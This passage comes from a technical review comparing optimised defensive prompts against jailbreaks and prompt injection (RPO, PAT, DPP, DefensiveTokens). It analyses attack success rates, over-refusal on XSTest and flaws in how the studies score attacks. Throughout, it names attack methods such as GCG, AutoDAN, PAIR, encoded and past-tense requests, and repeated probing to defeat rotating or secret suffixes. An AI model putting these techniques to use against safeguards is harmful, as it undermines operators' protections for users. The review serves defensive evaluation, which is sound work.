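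Automated tests are also less reliable for text than for images. Simple algorithms find errors in image models better than people do, but people are still better at finding jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with an automated search in 29 scenarios. Between them, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts. RPO was not part of the competition, so nobody knows how well it would have resisted these participants.

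### Rotating several suffixes

In the preprint, a jailbreak optimised against one suffix fails against others, so one option for defenders is to keep a collection of suffixes and switch between them.

The 4% for GCG only weakly supports this idea, because GCG strings are so fragile that any other string in place of the suffix might disrupt them just as well. AutoDAN's 18% is better evidence because its prompts are readable and probably less fragile.

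How much rotation helps depends on how often the attacker can try. Suppose the operator picks one of $K$ suffixes at random for every request, and the attacker has a prompt that always defeats one of them. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

With ten suffixes, an attacker has a 90% chance of meeting the right one within 22 attempts. The same chance takes about 2,300 attempts with 1,000 suffixes, but the operator needs roughly 4,000 hours on a graphics processor to find that many, at four hours each. Giving each account one fixed suffix would prevent the attacker from waiting for the right one, although opening more accounts would have the same effect as making more attempts.

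A better attacker would look for one prompt that defeats many suffixes. Zhou and colleagues accept that this may be possible and leave it to future work. Such an attack seems likely to be possible, since Zou and colleagues had already found single attack strings that worked on several models. To show that rotation works, researchers would have to optimise attacks against a growing number of suffixes and test those attacks on new suffixes. They should also compare RPO suffixes with random strings, to see whether the optimisation adds any protection beyond what variety provides.

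Rotating the suffix may be least useful against readable prompts. Nasr and colleagues observed that the same types of prompt succeed with and without a suffix, so these prompts probably exploit a weakness in the model that changing the suffix won't remove. Researchers could check this with little work by replaying the prompts behind the 98% result with a different suffix.

### Keeping the string secret

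A second reply is to hide the suffix, which can only help against attackers who need to know it. The reinforcement-learning attacker probably didn't need to. It received the methodology section of the RPO paper and feedback from the defended model, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention giving it the suffix. However, part of its feedback came from the model's probabilities for certain words, which many chat services don't reveal.

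Nasr and colleagues also tested Data Sentinel, which defends against hidden instructions by checking whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text. Their attacker redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

The competition gives some evidence in favour of secrecy. Participants didn't know whether a defence was present. With MELON, which relies on a hidden prompt, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but rose slightly from 1.9% to 2.4% on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. Across all models, participants still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON. An attacker who doesn't know the defence may need many more attempts, but some attacks still succeed when enough people try.

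MELON works differently from a suffix, so these numbers don't carry over to RPO. An operator who relies on a secret suffix would have to measure how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts, rather than report a single rate, and show that monitoring stops attackers before they have made enough attempts to succeed.

### Searching again after each new attack

Zhou and colleagues suggest a third reply but don't test it. RPO can train on any jailbreak, so an operator can add each new attack to the training set and search for another suffix.

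RPO's training set included GCG from the start, but Nasr and colleagues still reached a 96% success rate against RPO with GCG. Adding an attack to the training set therefore doesn't guarantee protection even against that attack, if the attacker runs it for longer or better. Defences that retrain the model on known attacks did no better in the same study. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which defends against hidden instructions, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.

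The attacker may also be faster. An operator needs about four hours to search for a new suffix, plus the time to generate attacks and test the result. A gradient-based attacker in *TAO-Attack* needs between a seventh and a quarter of the steps in a full GCG run for each request. Published counts can understate the attacker's work, though. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, leaves out the queries used to prepare the template for its strongest attack. But the attacker can reuse that template for every later request.

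Testing this reply would take several rounds. After each new search, researchers would run the same adaptive attacker against the new suffix, record how many steps it needs, and check that the old attacks still fail. Twenty tokens may not be enough to counter a growing list of attacks, so protection against the older ones could weaken. If the attacker needs 70 steps in the first round, 300 in the second and 2,000 in the third, the defence is improving. If the number stays near 70, each new suffix protects the model only for as long as the attacker takes to rerun the attack.

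## The cost to ordinary use, and objectives that count it

An operator adds a defensive suffix to every prompt, and most prompts are harmless. RPO's objective does not include these harmless prompts. Suppose one suffix makes a model refuse 99% of jailbroken requests and no harmless ones, while another makes it refuse 99.5% of jailbroken requests and 40% of harmless ones. The search would select the second because its safe loss is lower, at about 0.005 compared with 0.010.

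A suffix can have three drawbacks. The model may give worse answers to harmless questions, it may refuse them (over-refusal), and the operator has to process the extra tokens. Each should be measured separately, because a model that refuses nothing can still answer badly, and a general test of answer quality may contain too few sensitive questions to reveal over-refusal.

### Worse answers

Zhou and colleagues measured the first drawback with two standard tests. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

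| Model | MT-Bench without RPO | MT-Bench with RPO | MMLU without RPO | MMLU with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 5.96 | 50% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.18 | 6.05 | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.32 | 7.81 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.20 | 85% | 85% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but the test only requires choosing a letter, so a suffix could spoil the wording of many answers without affecting the score. MT-Bench is more sensitive to such damage. On that benchmark, Vicuna-13B with the suffix scored lower than an undefended Llama-2-7B, a model about half its size. Llama-2-7B lost little, perhaps because the search for the suffix had used that model.

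An average can't show whether all the answers became slightly worse or a few became useless. If most of Vicuna's answers kept their scores and the rest fell from the average score to the minimum of 1, a drop of 0.61 in the average would mean that the suffix ruined about 11% of all the answers. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 1.4%.

Some of these differences may be noise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the difference between two independent averages of 160 answers has a standard error of 0.34. The drops on Llama-2 and GPT-4 are well within that margin. But scores fell on all four models, and the average loss of 0.34 is about twice its standard error, so the suffix probably makes answers somewhat worse.

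### Short prompts and the apparent typing error

Zhou and colleagues saw little difference in the answers except where the model mentioned the suffix. In the example about cats, the model suggested that there was a typing error, then asked the user to clarify the latter part of the message, which the user had not written. Such a reply confuses an ordinary user and reveals to an attacker that the operator has added something to the prompt.

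This happened mainly with short instructions, probably because 20 strange tokens make up a larger share of a short prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding the suffix only to longer prompts, reasoning that stronger attacks also make the input longer. They did not test how this rule would change the MT-Bench scores or the ASR.

The rule would suit long role-play templates, and a safety-trained model usually refuses short, plain requests on its own, but some short attacks work. A 15-token request with a 20-token GCG suffix has 35 tokens, fewer than many ordinary questions. GCG succeeded on 58% of the JailbreakBench requests against the undefended Vicuna, and a length limit that let those prompts through would lose RPO's best result.

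A perplexity filter could catch GCG's short prompts, but not readable ones. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026) tested an attack that rewords the request in the past tense, which adds little text. It succeeded on 50% of requests against LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and on 11% when RPO was added. An operator who exempted short prompts would lose most of this protection. The operator would also have to measure the length of the whole conversation, since an attacker could spread a long jailbreak over several short messages.

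A suffix that reads like a normal instruction might avoid the problem without a length limit. Zhou and colleagues leave this option to future work.

### Extra computing

The third effect, extra computation, is small. At the speed estimated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, one A100 processes the 20-token suffix in about 2 milliseconds, which adds up to about half an hour over a million requests. SmoothLLM, by comparison, usually runs the model on ten copies of every prompt.

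A prefix can take even less computation than a suffix. If every prompt begins with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the result. It can't do this with a suffix, because how the model processes the suffix depends on the user's words before it. The model's remarks about typing errors also take computation, since it generates them one token at a time, but they matter more for the quality of the answer.

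### Harmless requests that look harmful

Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but they gave no figure and used general tests rather than one designed to find such refusals, like XSTest. XSTest contains harmless prompts worded like dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Hazimeh and colleagues ran RPO on XSTest when comparing it with their own defence. They used three diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill in several positions at a time instead of writing from left to right. The table shows the average ASR over nine attacks, the refusal rate on three ordinary tests (science questions, mathematics and programming) and the refusal rate on XSTest.

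| Model and defence | Average ASR | Refusals on ordinary tests | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| LLaDA, RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| LLaDA, self-reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| LLaDA 1.5, none | 61.05% | 0.00% | 10.00% |
| LLaDA 1.5, RPO | 42.53% | 0.74% | 28.33% |
| LLaDA 1.5, self-reminder | 26.62% | 0.56% | 20.56% |
| Dream-7B, none | 44.27% | 1.11% | 28.33% |
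| Dream-7B, RPO | 17.34% | 5.59% | 57.97% |
| Dream-7B, self-reminder | 13.86% | 2.62% | 27.49% |

RPO more than doubled XSTest refusals on every model, while refusals on ordinary tests stayed below 1% on the two LLaDA models. This explains how Zhou and colleagues could look for unnecessary refusals and find none. It also fits the earlier findings that safety prompts push both harmful and harmless requests towards refusal, since a harmless request that starts close to the boundary needs only a small push to be refused.

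The increase on LLaDA is too large to be chance, since the percentages fit 22 refusals in 180 prompts before and 51 after. The figure for Dream-7B is less certain, because no number of refusals out of 180 gives 57.97%. It fits 80 refusals in 138 answers or 40 in 69, so the count probably leaves out some answers. Dream-7B also refused 11.7% of the programming tasks with RPO and none without it, so on that model the harm went beyond sensitive questions.

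The self-reminder beat RPO on both main measures for all three models, with a lower average ASR and fewer refusals on XSTest. That is a poor result for an optimised string, since anyone can write a self-reminder in minutes. But diffusion models process the whole sequence in both directions, and some of the attacks exploit this, so the ranking may differ on models that generate text from left to right. Hazimeh and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own defence, ReFuse, than the other defences. ReFuse, which classifies the model's hidden states before it answers, had an average ASR of 3.31% on LLaDA and refused 15.56% of XSTest.

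How much over-refusal matters depends on who uses the service. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless requests like those in XSTest. At LLaDA's rates, RPO would prevent about 200 successful jailbreaks and cause about 1,600 extra refusals. An operator might accept this if the prevented answers were dangerous enough, but not if most contained information that is easy to find elsewhere.

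LLaDA's refusal rate of 0.19% on ordinary tests comes from a single refusal in 540 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 1%. At 1%, ordinary users would face almost 10,000 more refusals across the other 989,000 requests. A test of a few hundred prompts is too small to accurately measure a rate that matters at this scale.

### An objective with harmless questions in it

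Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which Mo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, includes performance on ordinary questions in its objective. The search alternates between optimising a 20-token attack suffix $a$ and a 15-token defensive prefix $d$. During the search, a harmful prompt consists of the prefix, the request $x_j$ and the suffix, in that order, while a harmless prompt consists of the prefix and an ordinary question $u_j$.

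The attack suffix lowers the adversarial loss summed over the 25 harmful requests:

$$\min_a \sum_{j=1}^{25} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{adv}}(d, x_j, a)$$

The prefix lowers a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_d \sum_{j=1}^{25} \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{help}}(d, u_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{safe}}(d, x_j, a)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{help}}$ is the negative log probability of a good answer to the harmless question. If a prefix makes the model refuse that question, the good answer becomes very improbable and the loss rises. Mo and colleagues call this optimisation a "min-min" problem, a more accurate name than RPO's "minimax".

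The harmful requests come from AdvBench. Mo and colleagues get the target refusals by giving each request to a model in plain words and using its answer, which works only if the model refuses. The harmless examples are 100 questions with answers from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries. Each round uses a sample of 25.

PAT replaces tokens using the same kind of search as RPO. It runs for 100 rounds, with 256 shortlisted tokens per position and 512 candidates per update. If each round updates each string once, the search evaluates about 3.8 million prompts, nearly five times as many as RPO's 800,000. Two-thirds of these evaluations are for the prefix, because the search must score every candidate prefix on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

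PAT's attacker also differs from RPO's. It responds after every change to the prefix, while RPO's responds only ten times. But PAT's attacker uses only one kind of attack, so the prefix is not tuned against AutoDAN, PAIR or the other readable attacks.

In the published algorithm, the harmless questions have less influence than the formula suggests. The program shortlists replacement tokens using the gradient of the safe loss alone, and considers the loss on harmless answers only when it picks the best candidate. It therefore chooses the least damaging of the tokens that seem to promote refusal, and never searches specifically for tokens that improve harmless answers.

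### What the weight does

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the search leaves out harmless questions, as RPO does, and at 1 it leaves out attacks. Suppose the search has three candidate prefixes with these invented losses.

| Prefix | Safe loss | Loss on harmless answers | Total at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Total at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Total at $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
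| Q | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| R | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

The search selects P at $\alpha = 0.2$, Q at 0.5 and R at 0.9, switching from P to Q at about 0.27 and from Q to R at about 0.83. The probability of the target refusal falls from 82% with P to 61% with Q and 22% with R. A small change in $\alpha$ may therefore have no effect, or may greatly reduce protection if it crosses one of the switching points.

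Real losses make $\alpha$ harder to interpret, because the published formula sums them over the target's tokens. A 50-token answer with a loss of 1.2 per token has a total loss of 60, while a 10-token refusal at 0.3 per token has a loss of 3. At $\alpha = 0.5$, reducing the harmless answer's loss by 5% would then count as much as making the refusal certain. Averaging each loss over its tokens would remove this imbalance. An operator could also set a limit on the harmless loss and choose the safest prefix below it. With a limit of 1.3, the search would choose Q without a weight.

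Mo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Vicuna-7B and found, as expected, that smaller values reduced both attack success rates and MMLU scores. Longer prefixes brought attack success rates close to zero, but a very long one could also lower MMLU scores.

The choice of harmless questions matters as much as their weight. Few search queries resemble the prompts in XSTest, so the objective would barely penalise a prefix that made the model refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. PAT could instead use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, as Zheng and colleagues did for DRO. Mo and colleagues tested usefulness only with MT-Bench and MMLU, so it is still unknown whether PAT causes less over-refusal than RPO on borderline requests.

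### Results on four models

Mo and colleagues optimised separate prefixes for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, they used a third prefix, optimised on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B by summing the two models' gradients and losses. The table shows the average ASR across GCG, AutoDAN, ICA, PAIR and TAP when the attackers did not know the defence.

| Model | ASR without PAT | ASR with PAT | MT-Bench without and with | MMLU without and with |
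|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% | 1.8% | 6.55, 6.68 | 51.2%, 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% | 0.8% | 6.75, 6.78 | 50.5%, 50.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 2.6% | 8.39, 8.06 | 64.6%, 60.8% |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 9.32, 8.77 | 78.8%, 77.3% |

PAT did not reduce MT-Bench scores on the two models for which Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix. Scores rose by 0.13 or less, which the researchers attribute to better coding and reasoning outweighing lower scores in science and the humanities, but a rise this small is more likely to be noise.

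The PAT prefix lowered MT-Bench scores on the GPT models, which were not used in the search. GPT-4 lost 0.55 points with PAT and 0.12 with RPO, even though RPO's search used no harmless questions. GPT-3.5 lost 0.33 with PAT and 0.51 with RPO. The term for harmless questions in PAT's objective seems to preserve the usefulness of the model used in the search, but this effect doesn't carry over reliably to other models, so an operator who borrows a prefix should measure usefulness again on the new model.

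The handwritten defences appear to have reduced performance far more on these models. The self-reminder lowered MT-Bench scores by about 3 points on both, compared with only 0.15 on Llama-2. Such a large drop suggests widespread refusals or a problem with the test, since the prompt only told the model to be harmless and helpful and to put safety first.

The self-reminder results have a clearer problem on Vicuna-7B, where all five attack success rates were unchanged. Even GCG's stayed at 92%, although almost any added sentence disturbs some GCG suffixes. A run that omitted the reminder, or a copied row, would explain this better than a real lack of effect. The reminder was also a single instruction to prioritise safety over helpfulness, without the second half that Xie and colleagues placed after the user's words. The Vicuna results therefore can't show how much better PAT is than a handwritten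 reminder.

The comparison is fairer on Llama-2-7B, where the two defences had similar attack success rates (ASR). The self-reminder averaged 1.4% and PAT 0.8%, which would be seven successes and four if each of the five attacks made 100 attempts. PAT's advantage was mainly in usefulness. It scored 6.78 on MT-Bench and 50.2% on MMLU, while the self-reminder scored 6.60 and 48.9%.

Mo and colleagues' scoring of attacks may also favour the defence. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, they counted an attack as a failure if the answer contained any phrase from a list that included "As an", "Hello" and "It seems". A harmful answer with a sentence beginning "As an example" would therefore count as a failed attack. For PAIR and TAP, an attack succeeded only if GPT-4 gave the answer the maximum score of 10. The same rules apply to the undefended model, so they can't explain the fall from 70.8% to 1.8% on their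 own, but the true success rate against the defended model may be higher than 1.8%.

PAT prefixes also transferred between open models. A prefix optimised on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Prefixes worked best on the model they were optimised on, and they transferred better between the two Llama models than between other pairs. Mo and colleagues suggest that this is because the Llama models have similar architecture and training data.

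Mo and colleagues also tried five handwritten attacks on the GPT models, using a persona, a dictated opening to the response, a ban on refusal phrases, an encoded request and a request in Bengali. With PAT, the average ASR fell from 18.8% to 1.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.8% to 0.8% on GPT-4. The most striking result was for encoded requests on GPT-3.5, where the ASR was 2% with PAT and 13% with the self-reminder. They think a meaningless string may work better across languages than an English sentence.

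The success rate of the attack that dictates the first words of the answer fell from 11% to 0% on GPT-3.5, so a defensive string can sometimes resist this kind of attack. The persona attack was AIM, the template that RPO barely weakened on Vicuna. But AIM succeeded on at most 10% of requests against the undefended GPT models, so testing PAT against it on Vicuna would be much more informative.

### When the attacker knows the prefix

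Mo and colleagues designed PAT for grey-box use, but they also tested what happens when the attacker knows both the prefix and the weights.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defence | PAT unknown | PAT known | Llama-2-7B, no defence | PAT unknown | PAT known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
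| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

PAT still blocked most attempts, but an attacker who could use all four attacks would succeed on at least 37% of requests against Vicuna. These figures depend on how strong the search is, and the gradient-based attacks in *TAO-Attack* later had much higher success rates against PAT.

AutoDAN, an attack that PAT did not train on, did best on both counts against Vicuna. The training attacker also had only 100 rounds to develop its suffix, so even GCG could improve when run against the finished prefix.

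Keeping the prefix secret may not be enough to stop PAIR. PAIR needs only the model's answers, so any user of a hosted service can run it against the defended model. If the 1% success rate on Vicuna came from prompts that PAIR had written against the undefended model, the rate for such a user could be much closer to 21%. The operator would then need to stop repeated attempts as well as hide the prefix.

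## Readable sentences and continuous vectors instead of meaningless strings

RPO and PAT search for strings of real tokens, whether or not the strings make sense to a reader. An operator could instead restrict the search to readable sentences, which staff can check, or search for vectors that don't correspond to any token. The choice affects how hard the search is, which models can use the result, and how far operators can trust it.

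### A genetic search for a sentence

Xiong and colleagues search for a readable defensive suffix, which they call a Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP). Their search method comes from AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that generates readable jailbreaks.

The search starts from a handwritten prompt. GPT-4 rewrites it several times without changing its meaning or length, which produces a population of candidates. Each candidate $d$ receives the score

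$$S(d) = \alpha \log p(y' \mid \tilde{x}, d) + \beta \log p(h \mid u, d)$$

where $y'$ is a refusal of the harmful request $\tilde{x}$, and $h$ is a good answer to the harmless question $u$. As in PAT, a candidate that makes the model refuse everything loses points on the harmless question.

Like the weight in PAT's objective, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can determine which candidate is selected. Xiong and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ for Llama-2-7B, and $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ for Mistral-7B, an open model with weaker safety training.

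The program then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Score the candidates and keep the best tenth unchanged.
2. Replace words in high-scoring candidates with synonyms, favouring synonyms that already appear in good candidates. Do this five times.
3. Exchange sentences between pairs of good candidates, and have GPT-4 reword about one in a hundred.

Each run uses one harmful request and one harmless question. The resulting population is the starting point for the next pair, so the candidates gradually adapt to many requests.

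DPP's formula uses jailbroken requests, but the paper describes the training data as 100 plain AdvBench requests with Llama-2's refusals and 100 ordinary questions with answers. If the program used these data unchanged, DPP was trained without an attacker, and every kind of attack in its tests was unseen during training.

The search needs the probability of a given answer but no gradients, although a table in the paper lists DPP as gradient-based. It still takes a lot of computation. If the program scores 64 candidates in each of six rounds per step, one pair of examples takes 76,800 evaluations. All 100 pairs would take about 7.7 million, nearly ten times as many as RPO's token search, and using GPT-4 adds fees. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the expense, though they also criticise RPO for its training time.

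### Results by attack and model

The table shows the success rates of attacks on DPP, both static prompts written for the undefended model and adaptive attacks. Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters and digits, and the last attack varies the settings that control how the model samples its answer.

| Attack | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, DPP static | Llama-2, DPP adaptive | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, DPP static | Mistral, DPP adaptive |
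|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 99% | 1% | not run | 99% | 0% | not run |
| ICA | 69% | 0% | 16% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 64% | 10% | 11% | 97% | 3% | 47% |
| GCG | 55% | 4% | 12% | 99% | 2% | 39% |
| PAIR | 10% | 4% | not run | 100% | 4% | 84% |
| TAP | 12% | 4% | not run | 100% | 2% | 84% |
| Sampling settings | not run | not run | 25% | not run | not run | 28% |

The static results are excellent on both models, but the adaptive results for PAIR and TAP on Mistral are poor. As with PAT, hiding the text would not stop these attacks. PAIR gets only 25 attempts per request under the paper's listed settings. Xiong and colleagues left both attacks out of the adaptive test on Llama-2 because both had performed poorly against that model without a defence. The adaptive average of 15.9% for Llama-2 therefore comes from an easier set of attacks than the 46.9% for Mistral.

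Other defences did worse on average in the same tests. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary questions that a language model rates above an older OpenAI model's answers.

| Defence | Llama-2, static | Llama-2, adaptive | Llama-2, win rate | Mistral, static | Mistral, adaptive | Mistral, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | | 81.4% | 98.5% | | 90.3% |
| Self-reminder | 6.3% | 24.1% | 64.8% | 48.2% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
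| Goal prioritisation | 10.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 22.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| RPO | 16.8% | 52.6% | 79.2% | | | |
| DPP | 3.8% | 15.9% | 83.0% | 2.0% | 46.9% | 75.1% |

RPO's average against adaptive attacks obscures a 92% success rate for GCG on Llama-2, the model on which Zhou and colleagues reported 0%. GCG succeeded only 55% of the time on the undefended model, so either the suffix makes Llama-2 easier to attack or the scoring counted confused answers as successes. With RPO's published suffix for Starling-7B, even static attacks succeeded often, at 78% for GCG and 98% for AutoDAN. The RPO preprint had reported 4% for static GCG on that model.

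DPP's scoring is also somewhat suspect. Xiong and colleagues counted successes by matching keywords, and for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP they treated any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The patch for Mistral reads: "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." A model that apologised and then gave the harmful answer would therefore have been counted as refusing. The success rates of 84% under adaptive attacks show that the apology is often missing, but the rates of 2% to 4% under static attacks could be too low by an unknown amount.

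DPP's effect on usefulness also varies. Xiong and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2 from three starting prompts, which gave win rates of 83.0%, 74.6% and 70.7%. The average, 76.1%, is about five points below the undefended model's win rate, so the claim of no loss depends on choosing the best run. On Mistral, the patch lowered the win rate by 15 points.

### Readable is not the same as understandable

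The best patch for Llama-2 is "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It doesn't mention safety, harm or refusal, yet adding it reduced the average static ASR from 51.5% to 3.8%. The search probably produced a sentence like this because of the heavy weight on helpful answers. It is less clear why the sentence protects the model. It may draw the model's attention back to the question and away from the attacker's text, or any polite sentence in that position might do the same. The experiments include no arbitrary sentence for comparison.

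The patch for Mistral is no easier to interpret. Synonym replacement probably turned a phrase like "harmful content" into "defective components", so the model might now apologise to a customer with a broken washing machine instead of answering. An operator can spot that risk by reading the patch, which would be impossible with an RPO suffix. But the operator can't tell from reading it whether the patch works, or against which attacks.

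Xiong and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, using GPT-4. DPP scored 57 and RPO 8,781, while the self-reminder, an ordinary English sentence, scored 298. Perplexity evidently measures how predictable a text is more than how easy it is to understand. The paper's 2024 title described DPP as "robust and interpretable", but the 2025 version in the *Findings* of the ACL conference has "robust and generalizable" in its title, and its abstract no longer describes the patches as interpretable.

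### Can rewording produce a defence?

In the RPO preprint, Zhou and colleagues argued that rewording changes a prompt too little to defend against more than a few jailbreaks. DPP's static results contradict this, since one sentence lowered the success rates of six quite different attacks on Mistral to 4% or less.

Their related claim, that rewording can't discover new designs, is better supported. Xiong and colleagues name the choice of starting prompt as a main limitation, because a poor one leads to a poor patch. One of their three Llama-2 patches is the self-reminder with a few words changed. It lowered the static ASR from the self-reminder's 6.3% to 2.5% and raised the win rate from 64.8% to 70.7%, but the adaptive ASR barely changed, from 24.1% to 23.9%.

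Defences against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model reads for its user, also provide evidence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used TextGrad, a general tool for improving prompts with a language model's feedback, to develop a defensive system prompt. GPT-4o gave the feedback over 150 steps, using eight examples per step. A response scored −1 if it followed the injected instruction, 1 if it was safe and better than the undefended model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

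The results depended heavily on the model. On one benchmark of fixed injections, the attack success rate fell from 51% to 0% on Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose to over 97% on Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the success on Llama-3-8B was partly misleading, because the prompt ruined the model's answers. On SEP, another benchmark, the share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of the undefended model fell from 50% to 1.1%. The reward can favour such a prompt. If a prompt lets 40% of injections through and improves half of the remaining answers, it gets an average reward of −0.1, while a prompt that makes every answer safe but useless gets 0. DPP's score at least measures how probable a good answer is.

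A language model can also keep revising the prompt while the system is in use. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model reviews its earlier responses, writes down attack patterns or safety rules, and adds them to later prompts. The paper calls this "self-reminder", although the original self-reminder was a fixed text. Such a prompt can adapt to new attacks, but the attacker's messages then influence its contents.

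### Five vectors in front of the prompt

Chen and colleagues' main proposal is a soft prompt rather than readable text. They add five new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train only the vectors that represent them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. These DefensiveTokens go before the whole input, and application developers can include them where security matters and leave them out elsewhere. This flexibility is an advantage over retraining the model but not over RPO, whose suffix is also optional.

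For each example, the training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p(y \mid t, x)$$

where $t$ is the five vectors, $x$ the input and $y$ the answer that the undefended model gave before anyone tampered with the data. Half of the 51,000 training examples contain an injected instruction and half are clean. In both halves, the correct output is the answer to the user's own task.

The main difference from jailbreak defence is that in prompt injection the user is trustworthy. RPO has to make the model refuse some users and help others. Against prompt injection, the model should do what the user asked whether or not there is an attack, so one loss covers both security and usefulness. For the same reason, the vectors offer no protection when the user is the attacker, and Chen and colleagues state that DefensiveTokens do not apply to jailbreaks.

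The vectors worked very well against fixed injections. On the largest benchmark, with 31,000 examples, they cut the average ASR over the four models from 27% to 0.24%, while the handwritten and evolved prompts left it above 11%. In a test where injections try to make the model call a harmful tool, the vectors cut the average from 27% to 5%, but the ASR on Qwen2.5 was still 16%.

GCG was much more successful. The attacker knew the five vectors and optimised a suffix with them in place. For comparison, the last column shows the result of retraining all the model's weights with the same loss and data.

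| Model | No defence | Evolved prompt | DefensiveTokens | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 31.6% | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 92.8% | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 70.8% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 46.2% |

DefensiveTokens cut the average attack success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 13 times as often against DefensiveTokens as against retraining, so Chen and colleagues understate the gap when they describe the tokens as slightly weaker against such attacks. These rates aren't comparable with those for jailbreaks, because the attacker only had to make the answer begin with one particular word.

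### Why vectors are easier to optimise

RPO can use gradients only to make a shortlist, because a token can't change slightly. A vector can move by a small amount in exactly the direction the gradient indicates, so the program can adjust all five vectors (about 20,000 numbers) at once without a shortlist. Training took one hour on four A100s, which is about as much computation as the estimate for RPO's token search, but it used about 2,000 times as many examples.

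Trained vectors can also take values that no real token has. Chen and colleagues added up the absolute values of the numbers in each vector and found an average of 34 for ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,332 for the trained ones. They conclude that it is almost impossible to find real tokens that protect as well. The size difference alone is weak evidence for this, because the vectors start from random values whose expected total is already about 3,300. When training started from the vectors of an English instruction instead, 20 tokens also cut the static ASR to zero, though the win rate was 25.7% rather than 29.0%.

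Results varied little between runs. Five repetitions on Llama-3.1-8B gave attack success rates (ASRs) between 1.5% and 4.2% on SEP. The number of vectors mattered more on some models than on others. A single vector lowered the ASR to 1% or less on both Llama models, but left it at 39% on Qwen2.5 and 70% on Falcon3.

Position had a large effect for both vectors and sentences, apparently in opposite directions. Five vectors at the end of the input stopped every fixed injection, but the win rate fell from 29% to 5%. At the start, they let through 0.5% of injections and barely lowered the win rate. Xiong and colleagues preferred the end for DPP, where adaptive GCG succeeded 15% of the time on average, against 57% when the patch came first. These findings are compatible, because text at the end strongly influences the answer in both cases, and a trained vector there may have too much influence.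 Chen and colleagues compared positions only under fixed injections, so a suffix of vectors might still resist GCG better than a prefix.

### Why vectors don't travel

An RPO suffix found on Llama-2 can go into GPT-4's text box, but a trained vector can't, because a text interface accepts only tokens from the model's vocabulary and none of them closely matches the vector. Zheng and colleagues found with DRO that replacing each vector with the nearest token doesn't help either. Even an open model can't use another model's vectors directly, because the numbers mean different things in each model and the vectors may differ in length. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors for each of their four models.

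Customers of a closed model can't train their own vectors, but the company that owns the model could train them and offer them as an option, which is how Chen and colleagues intend DefensiveTokens to reach developers.

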